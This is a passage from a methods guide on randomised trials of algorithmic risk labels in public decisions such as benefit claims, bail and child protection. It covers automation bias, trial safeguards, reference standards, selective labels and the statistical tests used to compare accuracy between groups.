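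The remedy is a notice in the label's place, stating that the computer withheld the label at random and not because of anything in the case. The Colorado workers knew about the trial and knew that chance decided which families had a score. Reviewers who know that researchers are watching may read files more carefully, but without a notice they would still see that labels were missing, and their own explanations could distort the results more.

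### Natural errors and planted ones

An experiment on automation bias needs wrong labels. Researchers can wait for the algorithm to make mistakes or deliberately add wrong labels, as SigmaRed Technologies proposed for Dutch visa applications.

Natural errors occur as often as they do in ordinary work, and on the same kinds of files. They involve no deception, because the office doesn't know which labels are wrong when it shows them. But they are scarce, with 150 in each group of 1,000 claims in the earlier example, and the office may have to wait months to identify them. Researchers can plant as many errors as they want, and they know from the start which labels are wrong.

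Wrong labels planted for an experiment may differ from the algorithm's real errors. Algorithms tend to fail on unusual files, such as those where the decisive fact is in a hospital letter the algorithm can't read. Flipping labels at random mostly puts wrong labels on ordinary files, where an experienced reviewer can see the contradiction, so the experiment may underestimate automation bias. Researchers who choose hard files instead may overestimate it.

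Planting errors in live cases also harms people. If the benefit office flips 100 correct labels among its 1,000 labelled claims, a quarter of the labels will be wrong, which is the break-even point from the earlier calculation. The office would lose the whole benefit of showing labels and make about 40 more wrong decisions because of labels it knew to be false. An office shouldn't do this when it can plant the same errors in cases where the decision has no effect.

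### Reviewing closed cases a second time

The office can use closed cases to have the same file reviewed with different labels. It draws 200 settled claims and removes the original decision, the label and everything that happened afterwards. It then makes three versions of each file, one with the algorithm's real label, one with the opposite label and one with none, and assigns them at random to three reviewers who have never handled the case. Because every file appears in all three versions, differences in difficulty between files cancel out. The correct answer may also be known already, at least for claims where the original decision didn't keep the office from learning the outcome. At 20 minutes each, the 600 reviews take 200 hours of staff time.

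As in the Dutch visa experiment, reviewing closed files is less realistic than reviewing live ones. Reviewers who know that nothing depends on their answer may rush. They can't phone the claimant, and the rules may have changed since the first decision. The office can make the task more realistic by telling staff that some files in the coming months will be tests, then mixing closed files into the normal queue. It then has to intercept any letters or payments before they go out and prevent calls to people whose claims ended long ago.

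Duplicate review can also work on live cases. Two reviewers decide the same claim independently, one with the label and one without, and a third settles any disagreement before the claimant hears anything. This keeps the review realistic and gives claimants more protection than usual, but it doubles the work and delays decisions. Researchers can also safely plant a wrong label in a live case this way, as long as the decision made under that label never counts.

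Live cases with natural errors are better for deciding whether to keep the labels, because they show the effect on the office's real mix of claims. Researchers can learn how reviewers react to a wrong label sooner, and with less risk, by using closed cases. An office that can run both tests should start with the closed cases, since a very large effect there would be a reason to redesign the label before trying it on live claims.

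### Safeguards and stopping rules

Withholding labels can also harm people. In the earlier example, the 1,000 claims reviewed without labels had 40 more wrong decisions than the 1,000 reviewed with them. If the office had known this in advance, it could hardly have justified hiding the labels. A trial is defensible when nobody knows whether the labels help, because then neither group is at a known disadvantage. This is often true of a new tool, and may be true of an old one that no one has tested. Every reviewer should still have the underlying facts, so files without labels must include the convictions, earlier reports or missed payments that the algorithm used to calculate the score.

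People outside the benefit office should approve the plan. Imai and colleagues report that Harvard University's review board approved the Dane County trial. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019) reports that the designers of a child-protection tool in Douglas County, Colorado, consulted ethicists' recommendations from a similar project in Pennsylvania, and that the county had the tool's use evaluated in an independent randomised trial. The benefit office should also keep its normal appeals open to everyone in the trial and let reviewers reveal a hidden label in an emergency. The office would log each such case, and the analysis would keep it in the group it was first assigned to.

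The plan should state who can stop the trial and on what evidence. A small committee with no stake in the algorithm should make that decision, and only its members should see results before the trial ends. A committee that checks five times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14 percent chance of stopping when the labels make no difference. It can lower that chance by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a p-value below 0.001. Many committees would accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of a benefit, since claimants lose money or liberty when a real harm is missed, whereas a false alarm only limits what the office learns.

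The committee often learns which decisions were wrong too late to protect the people affected. If the reference standard is an outcome a year after the decision, the last case may be closed before the committee knows whether the first was decided correctly. So it also needs signals that appear within days or weeks, such as a sudden rise in refusals, many successful appeals or a serious injury to a child whose case staff had closed. One tragic case can't show that the label or its absence was to blame, but the committee should look at the file at once. If a software fault shows reviewers the wrong person's label, the committee should stop the trial immediately, without waiting for a statistical test. When the trial ends, the office should reopen the decisions in both groups that it now knows were wrong, wherever it can still correct them.

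## Establishing which decisions were correct

Before an office can count errors, it needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on the label or on a reviewer who may have followed it. It can use later outcomes, a panel of experts, the results of appeals, or a full investigation of randomly chosen cases. These sources can give different results for the same decision. Suppose the judge releases the woman from the shoplifting case and the police arrest her again a month later. If the new arrest is the standard, her "high" label was right and releasing her was a mistake. A panel of experienced judges who read the hospital letter might still conclude that the file supported release.

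An office that wants to know whether labels improve the results of decisions needs outcome data. The panel's answer comes closer to measuring automation bias, which can occur only when the file contains evidence against the label.

### Later outcomes

Outcomes such as a new arrest or a missed court date are easy to collect and don't depend on an expert's opinion. But they are often proxies for what the office cares about. A new arrest, for example, is an imperfect sign of a new crime, because police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people.

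The label can also affect the outcome. If a "high" label leads a judge to order weekly drug tests, the label may look right only because the tests uncover violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A caseworker who responds to a "high" label by helping a family in time can prevent the predicted harm, which makes the label look wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on proxy outcomes, criticises predictive methods that treat decisions and outcomes as independent. The office should at least choose an outcome that staff record in the same way for everyone, such as a missed court date instead of a failed drug test.

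A single outcome may not be enough to determine which decision was correct. A risk score predicts what will happen if the official doesn't intervene, but Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a good decision also depends on what will happen if the official does. For example, some defendants would commit a new crime whether or not the judge set cash bail. The usual scoring counts bail as the correct decision for them, even though it would not prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit and explain that accounting for both possible outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions.

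### Expert panels

An expert panel works from the file, so it can also judge cases whose outcome nobody will ever see. Each expert should get the file as it stood when the reviewer received it, but without the label. Removing the label from the final file isn't enough, because the label may have influenced what the reviewer added. If a "high" label prompted the reviewer to ask for three more bank statements, a panel that sees those statements has more in which to find fault. The experts also shouldn't see the reviewer's decision or notes.

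Experts also make mistakes. If three experts are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. The remaining errors still distort the result for mislabelled cases. In the benefit office, each group had 150 mislabelled claims and 850 correctly labelled ones. A panel that is wrong about a random 10 percent of claims would identify 135 of the mislabelled claims, but would also call 85 of the correctly labelled ones mislabelled. Nearly two fifths of the 220 claims it called mislabelled would therefore be correctly labelled.

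Labels lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on the 135 and raised it by 10 points on the 85. The panel got the 85 wrong, so it counts that gain as a loss. The measured loss is (135 × 30 + 85 × 10) / 220, or about 22 points, instead of the true 30.

It is better for the office to report the result both for cases on which the experts were unanimous and for all cases decided by majority. Keeping only the unanimous cases would remove many hard files, where reviewers may rely most on the label. But if experts with plenty of time still split on a file, a reviewer who followed the label there hasn't clearly made a mistake.

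Agreement doesn't prove experts are right, because they may share a bias. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues for cases with no observed outcome. If several decision-makers consistently reject such a case, the analyst assumes it would have turned out badly. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a similar approach in simulations that vary the bias experts share. The approach did better than the alternatives in every setting except one, which the paper calls its failure mode. In an automation bias experiment, the panel should include people who haven't worked with the algorithm, since experts who have seen its labels for years may have learned to judge as it does.

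### Appeals

A successful appeal shows that a tribunal or a senior official found the decision wrong. When an office refuses a claim, the claimant has the strongest reason to contest an error and does the work of finding it. But nobody appeals a payment they shouldn't have received, so appeals identify only wrongful refusals.

The label can also affect who appeals. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 40 claims in the unlabelled group and 60 in the labelled group. If 30 percent of the wrongly refused claimants in the unlabelled group appeal and win, but only 20 percent in the labelled group do because a letter mentioning "high risk" discouraged some of them, the office sees 12 successful appeals from each group. The appeals would show no difference, although the labels caused 20 more wrongful refusals. A tribunal that sees the label might also defer to it.

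### Full investigation of a random sample

The benefit office could instead pick 100 claims at random from each group and investigate them fully, whatever the reviewer decided. Because the sample is random, the results apply to the whole group, including claims that reviewers would have paid without a check. The investigators shouldn't know the label or the reviewer's decision. This is probably the best standard when the right answer is a fact that already exists, such as whether a claimant has undeclared income. But it is expensive, and a sample of 100 would contain only about 15 mislabelled claims. The office can investigate a larger share of the rarer kinds of case if it gives each of those cases less weight in the totals.

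Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already has part of this arrangement. It uses an algorithm to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, staff review both high-risk requests and requests from a control group. They don't see a risk rating or know whether the algorithm sent them the request. According to a later DWP description with the same title, the control group is a random sample, and the algorithm is about three times as effective as random sampling at finding fraud risk.

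Hiding the rating is a good safeguard, but the department counts a high-risk request as a correct referral when a staff member refuses payment. The reference standard is therefore an ordinary staff decision. An experiment on automation bias couldn't use it, because every reviewer's decision would be correct by definition.

It also weakens the department's fairness test. DWP found that the algorithm referred claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and that staff were also more likely to refuse the younger claimants after a referral. DWP took this as a sign that the referrals matched the real risk. The figures would look the same if staff and algorithm were both too suspicious of young people. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to investigate a sample of the refusals.

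### Systems whose labels supposedly can't be wrong

Some owners of such systems would say that an experiment can't have mislabelled cases because their algorithm only sorts cases into groups. SigmaRed Technologies wrote of the Dutch visa system that "there is no concept of a wrong grouping", and concluded that error measures such as the false positive rate don't apply. This is right in the narrow sense that the software has applied its rule correctly if a group it puts in the risk category has the refusal and match rates the rule specifies.

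But a visa decision can still be wrong, and a label can push an officer towards the wrong decision. The company implicitly accepts this when it recommends monitoring the system for "potential misclassifications". Its example is a nationality whose members start to overstay their visas after a crisis at home. Because the system uses five years of data, the group could keep its favourable profile long after that profile stopped being accurate.

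An experiment can avoid the dispute by stating in advance which decision each label favours. For visas, "fast" would favour approval, "intensive" would favour refusal, and "regular" would favour neither. An application is then mislabelled if it is labelled "intensive" but meets the legal conditions for a visa, or is labelled "fast" but doesn't meet them. If the ministry insists that a track predicts only how much work an application will need, the office can test that claim separately by giving a random sample from every track the same thorough check and recording how often the extra work finds anything.

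### The selective labels problem

Bail decisions are harder to check because the right answer depends on what the defendant would do if released. The court can see whether a released defendant offends before trial, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. "Labels" here means those outcomes, not risk labels.

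Judges release defendants who seem safe, so the people released aren't a random sample of defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm trained on observed outcomes therefore predicts what happens among people a human has already selected, which is a narrower group than its users think. For some defendants there may be no outcomes at all. The paper gives the example of New Hampshire, where a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

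*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is common wherever officials screen people in or out. In child protection, the observed and unobserved cases are reversed. Foster placements, for example, are observed only among families that the agency decided to investigate.

### How random assignment reveals the change in errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a randomised experiment can measure how much labels change the error rate, even though the error rate itself is unknown.

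| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 760 |
| Released and offended (false negatives) | 150 | 140 |
| Released and did not offend (true negatives) | 600 | 620 |
| Detained | 250 | 240 |

The court can count the false negatives, which fall from 150 to 140, or by 1 percentage point.

Nobody can count the false positives, the detained defendants who would not have offended if released. But let *S* be the number of defendants in each group who would not offend if released. Their number doesn't depend on what the judge sees, so random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge either releases each of them, which is a true negative, or detains them, which is a false positive. The number of false positives is therefore *S* − 600 without labels and *S* − 620 with them. The change is:

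(*S* − 620) − (*S* − 600) = −20

The unknown *S* cancels out. False positives fall by 20, or 2 percentage points, because true negatives rise by 20. Together with the fall in false negatives, total error falls by 3 points. In general:

change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

(One line of the published 2025 article omits the minus sign, but the 2024 preprint includes it, and the final theorem is correct in both.) If an office considers one kind of error worse, it can weight the two changes before adding them.

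Neither group's total error rate is known exactly. *S* must be at least 620, because that many defendants in the labelled group went free without offending, and at most 850, because 150 in the unlabelled group offended. The total error rate is therefore between 17 and 40 percent without labels and between 14 and 37 percent with them, but it is 3 points lower with labels for any value of *S*.

The same reasoning applies to the benefit office, where an investigation reveals whether a claim was justified. If investigators search equally hard in both groups and find 20 more unjustified claims in the labelled group, reviewers in that group must have paid 20 fewer unjustified claims without an investigation.

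Some offices may prefer not to reason about what detained people would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an alternative that assigns a penalty to each final outcome and each decision. In the example, labels reduce offences from 150 to 140 and detentions from 250 to 240, so they lower the total penalty as long as the penalties for offences and detentions are positive. This calculation applies the same penalty to every detention, including those of people who would have offended.

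### What the method assumes

The first assumption is that cases are assigned at random, and that each has a real chance of being placed in either group. The second is that seeing a label in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. The third is that the label affects outcomes only through the analyst's recorded decision. Offices are most likely to violate this third assumption without noticing.

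Imai and colleagues report that the judge in Dane County could not only release or detain people but also order conditions such as monitoring, which they left out of their analysis for simplicity. Suppose that labels don't change whom a judge releases, but lead the judge to put ankle monitors on some of the people released, which deters 20 of them from offending. Both groups have 750 releases, but offences fall from 150 to 130 and true negatives rise from 600 to 620. By this method, false negatives and false positives would each fall by 2 points, and total error by 4. The drop in offences is real, but the judge detained the same people, so the labels prevented no needless detention.

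The remedy is to treat monitoring as an intervention too. The court would then count only releases without conditions as releases in the table, and define *S* as the number of people who wouldn't offend if released without conditions.

The method allows for the judge relying on information that isn't in the analyst's data, such as a hospital letter, a lawyer's argument or the defendant's manner. This is its main advantage over statistical adjustment of past decisions.

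### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

The court may also want to know how well the algorithm would decide without a judge. No group in the trial received decisions from the algorithm alone, so the same subtraction doesn't work. The next table divides the defendants by label. In each trial group, the algorithm labelled 700 defendants "low" and 300 "high".

| | Without labels | With labels |
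|---|---|---|
| "Low", released, did not offend | 520 | 550 |
| "Low", released, offended | 100 | 110 |
| "Low", detained | 80 | 40 |
| "High", released, did not offend | 80 | 70 |
| "High", released, offended | 50 | 30 |
| "High", detained | 170 | 200 |

Suppose the algorithm alone would release everyone labelled "low" and detain everyone labelled "high". The judge who saw no labels released 130 "high" defendants, so their outcomes are known. By detaining them, the algorithm would prevent 50 false negatives but add 80 false positives, a net increase of 30 errors.

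The algorithm would also release the 80 "low" defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have offended. If none of them had, releasing them would remove 80 errors, and the algorithm would make 50 fewer errors than the judge overall. If all of them had, it would make 110 more.

The labelled group narrows this range. In that group, 110 "low" defendants offended after release and 550 did not. Apart from chance differences, the 700 "low" defendants in the unlabelled group should therefore include at least 110 who would offend if released and at least 550 who would not. The judge released only 100 and 520 of them, so the 80 detained must include at least 10 who would have offended and at least 30 who would not. The algorithm would then make between 30 fewer and 50 more errors than the judge, which puts its error rate between 3 percentage points lower and 5 points higher,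 so the court in this example still couldn't tell which is better.

The range would be narrower if the judge had detained fewer "low" defendants. The method also works for algorithms that nobody used in the trial, as long as the analyst can run them on the stored data. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it with Llama 3, a language model, using the same inputs as the Public Safety Assessment.

Getting a single number requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one by assuming that, among people with the same recorded data, it is effectively random whose outcome the analyst sees, and that every type of person has some chance of having their outcome seen. The first assumption fails if a judge releases one of two defendants with the same recorded data because of a hospital letter that was not recorded, and the second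 fails if the law rules out release for some charges.

### Accuracy on mislabelled cases

The same table gives partial evidence about automation bias. Of the defendants wrongly labelled "high", who would not offend, the judge released 80 without labels and 70 with them. Of those wrongly labelled "low", who would offend, the judge released 100 without labels and 110 with them. Labels therefore caused a net 20 additional errors in mislabelled cases. They prevented 50 in correctly labelled cases, so errors fell by 30 overall.

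The court can't turn those 20 errors into an accuracy rate, because it doesn't know how many labels were wrong. At least 80 of the 300 "high" labels were wrong, because 80 people with that label went free and didn't offend. At most 250 were wrong, because 50 people with that label did offend. Between 110 and 150 of the "low" labels were wrong. The total is therefore between 190 and 400, so labels lowered accuracy on mislabelled cases by 5 to 10.5 points. Accuracy without labels could have been anywhere from 25 to 57 percent.

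More lenient judges can supply some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes earlier research that used near-random assignment of cases to judges who differ in how many defendants they release. Suppose a lenient judge in the same court releases 270 of 300 comparable "high" defendants, of whom 110 offend and 160 do not. Then between 160 and 190 of the "high" labels were wrong, instead of between 80 and 250. The 10 additional errors on wrong "high" labels now amount to a loss of 5 to 6 points, rather than 4 to 12.5. This works only if the lenient judge's defendants are like the other judges' defendants and would behave the same way whichever judge released them.

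A court with a single judge, as in the Dane County trial, can't make that comparison, but it can ask a blinded panel to read a random sample of files from detained defendants. The panel can identify the files that contained good evidence against the label, though it can't say for certain who would have offended if released.

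## Testing whether accuracy differs between the two groups

Once the benefit office knows which decisions were right, it can test whether the gap in accuracy between its two groups is larger than chance would usually produce. Reviewers got 825 of 1,000 claims right with the label and 785 of 1,000 without it. Two random groups would seldom match exactly even if labels had no effect. The size of the gap that chance can produce depends on what the office randomized, so a test that suits one design can be badly wrong for another.

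| What the office did | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Randomised single claims | Two-proportion z-test or chi-squared test, or Fisher's exact test if there are few claims |
| Had each claim reviewed both with and without the label | McNemar's test |
| Randomised whole reviewers | t-test on the reviewers' accuracy rates, or a z-test corrected for the design effect |
| Randomised claims within each reviewer's caseload | Mixed-effects model, or a randomisation test within reviewers |

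### Comparing two proportions

The two-proportion z-test starts from the assumption that labels make no difference, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Both groups would then have the same underlying accuracy, and the best estimate of it is the share of right decisions in both groups together, 1,610 out of 2,000 or 80.5 percent. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would open between two such groups:

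√(0.805 × 0.195 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0177, or 1.77 percentage points

The observed gap of 4.0 points is 2.26 times its standard error, so z = 2.26. If labels had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur with probability 0.024. This p-value is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that labels have no effect, which also depends on how plausible an effect was before the trial.

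A 95% confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The office calculates it as the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The standard error for the interval uses each group's own accuracy, though this makes almost no difference here. So labels probably help, but they could be preventing anywhere from about 5 to 75 errors per 1,000 claims.

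For the mislabelled claims, accuracy falls from 105 out of 150 to 60 out of 150, a gap of −30 points. The standard error is 5.7 points, so z = −5.2. If accuracy were the same in both groups, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million trials. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 19 points to one of 41. It is about three times as wide as the interval for all claims because there are so few mislabelled ones, but the effect is large enough that its direction is clear.

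The chi-squared test gives the same answer by another route. Without any effect, each group should have 805 right decisions and 195 wrong ones, and all four actual counts differ from these by 20. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

400/805 + 400/805 + 400/195 + 400/195 = 5.10

This chi-squared statistic is *z* squared, and the p-value is again 0.024. The two tests are equivalent when there are two groups and a decision is either right or wrong. The chi-squared statistic has no sign, so the office has to look at the percentages to see which group did better. Unlike the *z*-test, the chi-squared test can also compare more than two groups, such as officers who saw three different tracks on a visa application.

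The z-test also works on the agreement rate. In the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published for Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases after seeing it and in 659 of 943 cases without seeing it. These counts give z = 2.75 and p = 0.006, with an interval of about 1.6 to 9.7 points for the increase.

Both tests rely on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation when counts are small. A common rule is to use Fisher's exact test if any expected count is below 5. Suppose a pilot has only 20 mislabelled claims, and reviewers get 8 out of 10 right without the label and 3 out of 10 right with it. The expected number of wrong decisions is 4.5 in each group. The z-test gives p = 0.025, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.07. Fisher's p-value is the share of all possible ways of distributing the 11 right decisions among the 20 claims that would make the groups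 differ at least this much.

Fisher's test keeps false alarms below the stated rate but misses many real effects. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the pilot, this version gives p = 0.038. With so few claims, the choice of test can determine whether the result is significant, so the office should register the test along with its main measure.

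### Unknown right answers and weighted errors

A court that faces the selective labels problem can't run the z-test on its judge's accuracy, but it can still test the change in errors. To do this, Ben-Michael and colleagues score each defendant 1 after a release that led to an offence, −1 after a release that did not, and 0 after a detention. In the court example from the previous section, the average score is (150 − 600) / 1,000, or −0.45, without labels and (140 − 620) / 1,000, or −0.48, with them. The difference, −0.03, is the 3-point fall in total error.

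These numbers vary more than a simple record of right and wrong decisions would, so the standard error is larger, at 3.3 points. The 95% interval runs from 9.4 points fewer errors to 3.4 points more, so the court can't tell whether labels help. If the court had known the right answer in every case, and the error rates had been 25 and 22 percent, the standard error would have been 1.9 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduce some of the uncertainty by also predicting decisions and outcomes from facts such as age and charge. In a randomised trial, poor predictions make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it when there are many cases.

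The same approach works when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the benefit office, labels are estimated to help as long as a false positive is less than three times as bad as a false negative. Ben-Michael and colleagues test each possible multiple twice, once with the null hypothesis that labels are no better than no labels and once with the null hypothesis that they are no worse. For the benefit office, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level favours labels only if a false positive is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false negative. The labels are not significantly worse at any multiple. Evidence that they are worse would have to come from the rise in false positives from 95 to 115, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven (p = 0.14). A manager who considers false positives four times as bad therefore has an estimate that favours hiding the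 labels, but no firm evidence that hiding them is better.

### Cases reviewed twice

Suppose the office arranges a duplicate review of 500 claims, with one decision made with the label and one without it.

| | Right without the label | Wrong without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the label | 350 | 60 |
| Wrong with the label | 35 | 55 |

The 405 claims in which both reviewers were right or both were wrong don't show which condition is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 95. If labels made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 95 tosses of a fair coin. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

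(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 625 / 95 = 6.58

Labels raised accuracy from 77 to 82 percent, a gain of 5 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.8, p ≈ 0.01).

*Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, warns that the chi-squared test and Fisher's test ignore such pairing. If the office treated its 1,000 reviews as 1,000 separate claims, it would get p = 0.05 instead of 0.01. A hard file is hard for both reviewers, so comparing them on the same file removes a source of chance variation that remains in the unpaired test.

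McNemar's test has several versions. The exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly, gives p = 0.013 here, and the mid-p version gives 0.010. With fewer claims, one version can give a significant result when another doesn't. Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a study of 161 cancer patients in which 16 had a complete response only after an additional treatment and 6 only before it. The ordinary version gave p = 0.033, the exact version 0.053 and the mid-p version 0.035.

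Fagerland and colleagues also compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5 percent level should raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of such trials. The exact version averaged 2.0 percent, so it is stricter than its stated level. The mid-p version averaged 3.5 percent and never exceeded 5 percent. The ordinary version averaged 4.3 percent and often exceeded 5 percent, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact version, and *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, describes mid-p as the usual preference for small and moderate samples.

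McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent. That is reasonable if many reviewers share the work and are randomly assigned to see the label. If the same two people review all 500 claims and the same one always sees the label, the test can't distinguish the label's effect from differences between the two people.

### When the office randomises whole reviewers

Suppose the office had instead randomised reviewers with 50 claims each, assigning 20 reviewers to see labels on every claim and 20 to see none. The totals could still be 825 and 785 right decisions out of 1,000, but they would be weaker evidence. If chance put a few unusually accurate reviewers in the labelled group, their decisions on all 50 claims would raise that group's accuracy.

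The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how serious this is. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters, here reviewers. With an average accuracy of 80.5 percent, even an ICC of 0.02 means that reviewers' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.6 points. About two thirds of reviewers would then be between 75 and 86 percent, a range many offices would find unremarkable.

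The design effect is the factor by which such differences increase the variance of the result. If *m* is the number of cases per reviewer, then:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC = 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98

The square root of the design effect is 1.41, so the standard error rises from 1.77 to 2.49 points. With this larger error, the gap of 4 points gives z = 1.60 and p = 0.11 instead of p = 0.024, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. The 2,000 claims contain about as much information as 1,010 independent ones.

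Because the formula multiplies the ICC by the size of the cluster, a small ICC in large clusters can increase the standard error more than a large ICC in small clusters. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that an ICC of 0.01 increases the standard error by 4 percent with 10 cases per cluster, but more than triples it with 1,000. In the Colorado child-protection trial, where the clusters were households, Grimon and Mills assumed an ICC of 0.4 and an average of two children per household when they calculated the smallest effect the trial could detect. Siblings are far more alike than claims handled by the same reviewer, but the design effect for households of exactly two children is only 1.4.

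The office can avoid the formula by calculating each reviewer's accuracy rate and using a t-test to compare the 20 rates in one group with the 20 in the other. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, describe this as the simplest approach and say it remains reliable with few clusters (here, reviewers). Forty reviewers give only a rough estimate of how much reviewers vary, and the t-test allows for this. With *K* reviewers in each group, the test has 2*K* − 2 degrees of freedom, or 38 here, which would raise the p-value from 0.11 to about 0.12. The correction matters more with fewer reviewers, and Hemming and Taljaard recommend it for trials with fewer than about 40 clusters.

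They also warn that for yes-or-no outcomes, the ICC in a design effect must be on the scale of proportions. Software for logistic models often reports the ICC on the log-odds scale, and using that value gives the wrong design effect.

### When each reviewer has claims in both groups

If each reviewer gets 25 claims with the label and 25 without it, differences in accuracy between reviewers cancel out, and the standard error returns to about 1.8 points.

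Reviewers may also differ in how they respond to labels, and these differences don't cancel out. Suppose labels raise accuracy by 4 points on average, but the effect has a standard deviation of 8 points between reviewers, so some improve a lot and others get worse. With 40 reviewers, this adds 8² / 40, or 1.6, to a variance of about 3.1, which raises the standard error to 2.2 points and p to about 0.07. The office needs this larger standard error to predict how labels will affect future staff, but it can use the smaller one if it only wants to know how labels affected these 40 reviewers.

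Analysts often overlook clustering when a trial randomises individuals. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* cites a review of 42 such trials published in the *BMJ* in 2002. Some form of clustering was present in 38 of them, for example because patients shared a doctor, but only four analyses handled it correctly. Ignoring clustering doesn't bias the estimated effect, but it can make the standard error too small, so analysts find effects that aren't real too often.

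Randomising whole reviewers prevents spillover between labelled and unlabelled cases, but multiplies the standard error by 1.41 in this example. It gives a clearer result than randomising single cases only if spillover would reduce the measured effect by more than about 29 percent. In the earlier example based on Raji and Liu's model, spillover reduced it by a third, which would be barely enough to justify randomising reviewers. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect would be 3.45, and the reduction would have to be almost half to justify it.

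### One model for labels, errors and reviewers

A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate how labels affect accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled claims while also allowing for differences between reviewers. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of a right decision. (The odds are the number of right decisions for each wrong one, so an accuracy of 80 percent means odds of 4.) For each claim:

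log odds of a right decision = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × shown + *b*₂ × wrong + *b*₃ × shown × wrong + *u* + *v* × shown

Here "shown" is 1 if the reviewer saw the label, "wrong" is 1 if the claim is mislabelled, and both are otherwise 0. The four *b*'s are the same for everyone, while *u* and *v* vary by reviewer. A reviewer with a high *u* is more accurate than average without labels, and one with a high *v* gains more than average from seeing them. The model treats the *u*'s and *v*'s as normally distributed rather than estimating each one freely. It estimates how widely they vary and whether they are correlated, since weaker reviewers may gain most.

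The table from the benefit office shows what the *b*'s mean, if we leave out the reviewer terms for a moment.

| | Odds, label hidden | Odds, label shown | Label multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled claims | 4.00 (80%) | 9.00 (90%) | 2.25 |
| Mislabelled claims | 2.33 (70%) | 0.67 (40%) | 0.29 |

The first coefficient, *b*₁, is the effect of a correct label, 0.81, which is the logarithm of 2.25. The second, *b*₂, is −0.54, because reviewers do worse on mislabelled claims even without the label. The interaction, *b*₃, is the difference between the label's effects on the two kinds of claim. A correct label multiplies a reviewer's odds of being right by 2.25, while a wrong label multiplies them by 0.29, about an eighth as much, so *b*₃ is the logarithm of roughly an eighth, or −2.06.

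To check for automation bias, the office should test *b*₁ + *b*₃, which is the label's effect on mislabelled claims. Here it is −1.25, with z = −5.1, close to the −5.2 from the simple test. A significant interaction isn't enough, because *b*₃ can be negative without automation bias. For example, if labels raised accuracy from 80 to 90 percent on correctly labelled claims and had no effect on mislabelled ones, *b*₃ would be −0.81.

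The model gives each reviewer a single *v*, which shifts accuracy in the same direction whether the label is correct or wrong. A reviewer who follows labels closely, however, gains more than average from correct labels and loses more than average from wrong ones. A third reviewer term, multiplied by both "shown" and "wrong", would fix this. But each of the 40 reviewers has only about seven or eight mislabelled claims and sees the label on half of them, so the office may have too little data to estimate how much this term varies between reviewers.

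*Stuck on Suggestions* used a simpler model for pathologists' numerical estimates. The model predicted each final estimate from the pathologist's own earlier estimate and the AI's, and let pathologists differ in their average level but not in their response to the advice. It can therefore test whether advice shifts estimates on average, but not whether a few pathologists account for most of the shift.

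*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on easy identification tasks, using only those in which the AI's advice was wrong. After adjustment for knowledge of AI, trust in AI, practice scores, sex and age, the predicted probability of following the wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets (interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The groups clearly differ, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be cadets, so the difference may have causes other than being a cadet. Because the analysis excludes tasks with correct advice or no advice, it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistake unaided.

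The office should keep the reviewer terms even if they are not statistically significant, since Hemming and Taljaard advise against using a significance test to decide whether to allow for clustering. It should also convert the coefficients into percentage points, because few managers can interpret a log odds of −1.25. It can do this by using the model to predict each claim's result with and without the label, then averaging the differences.

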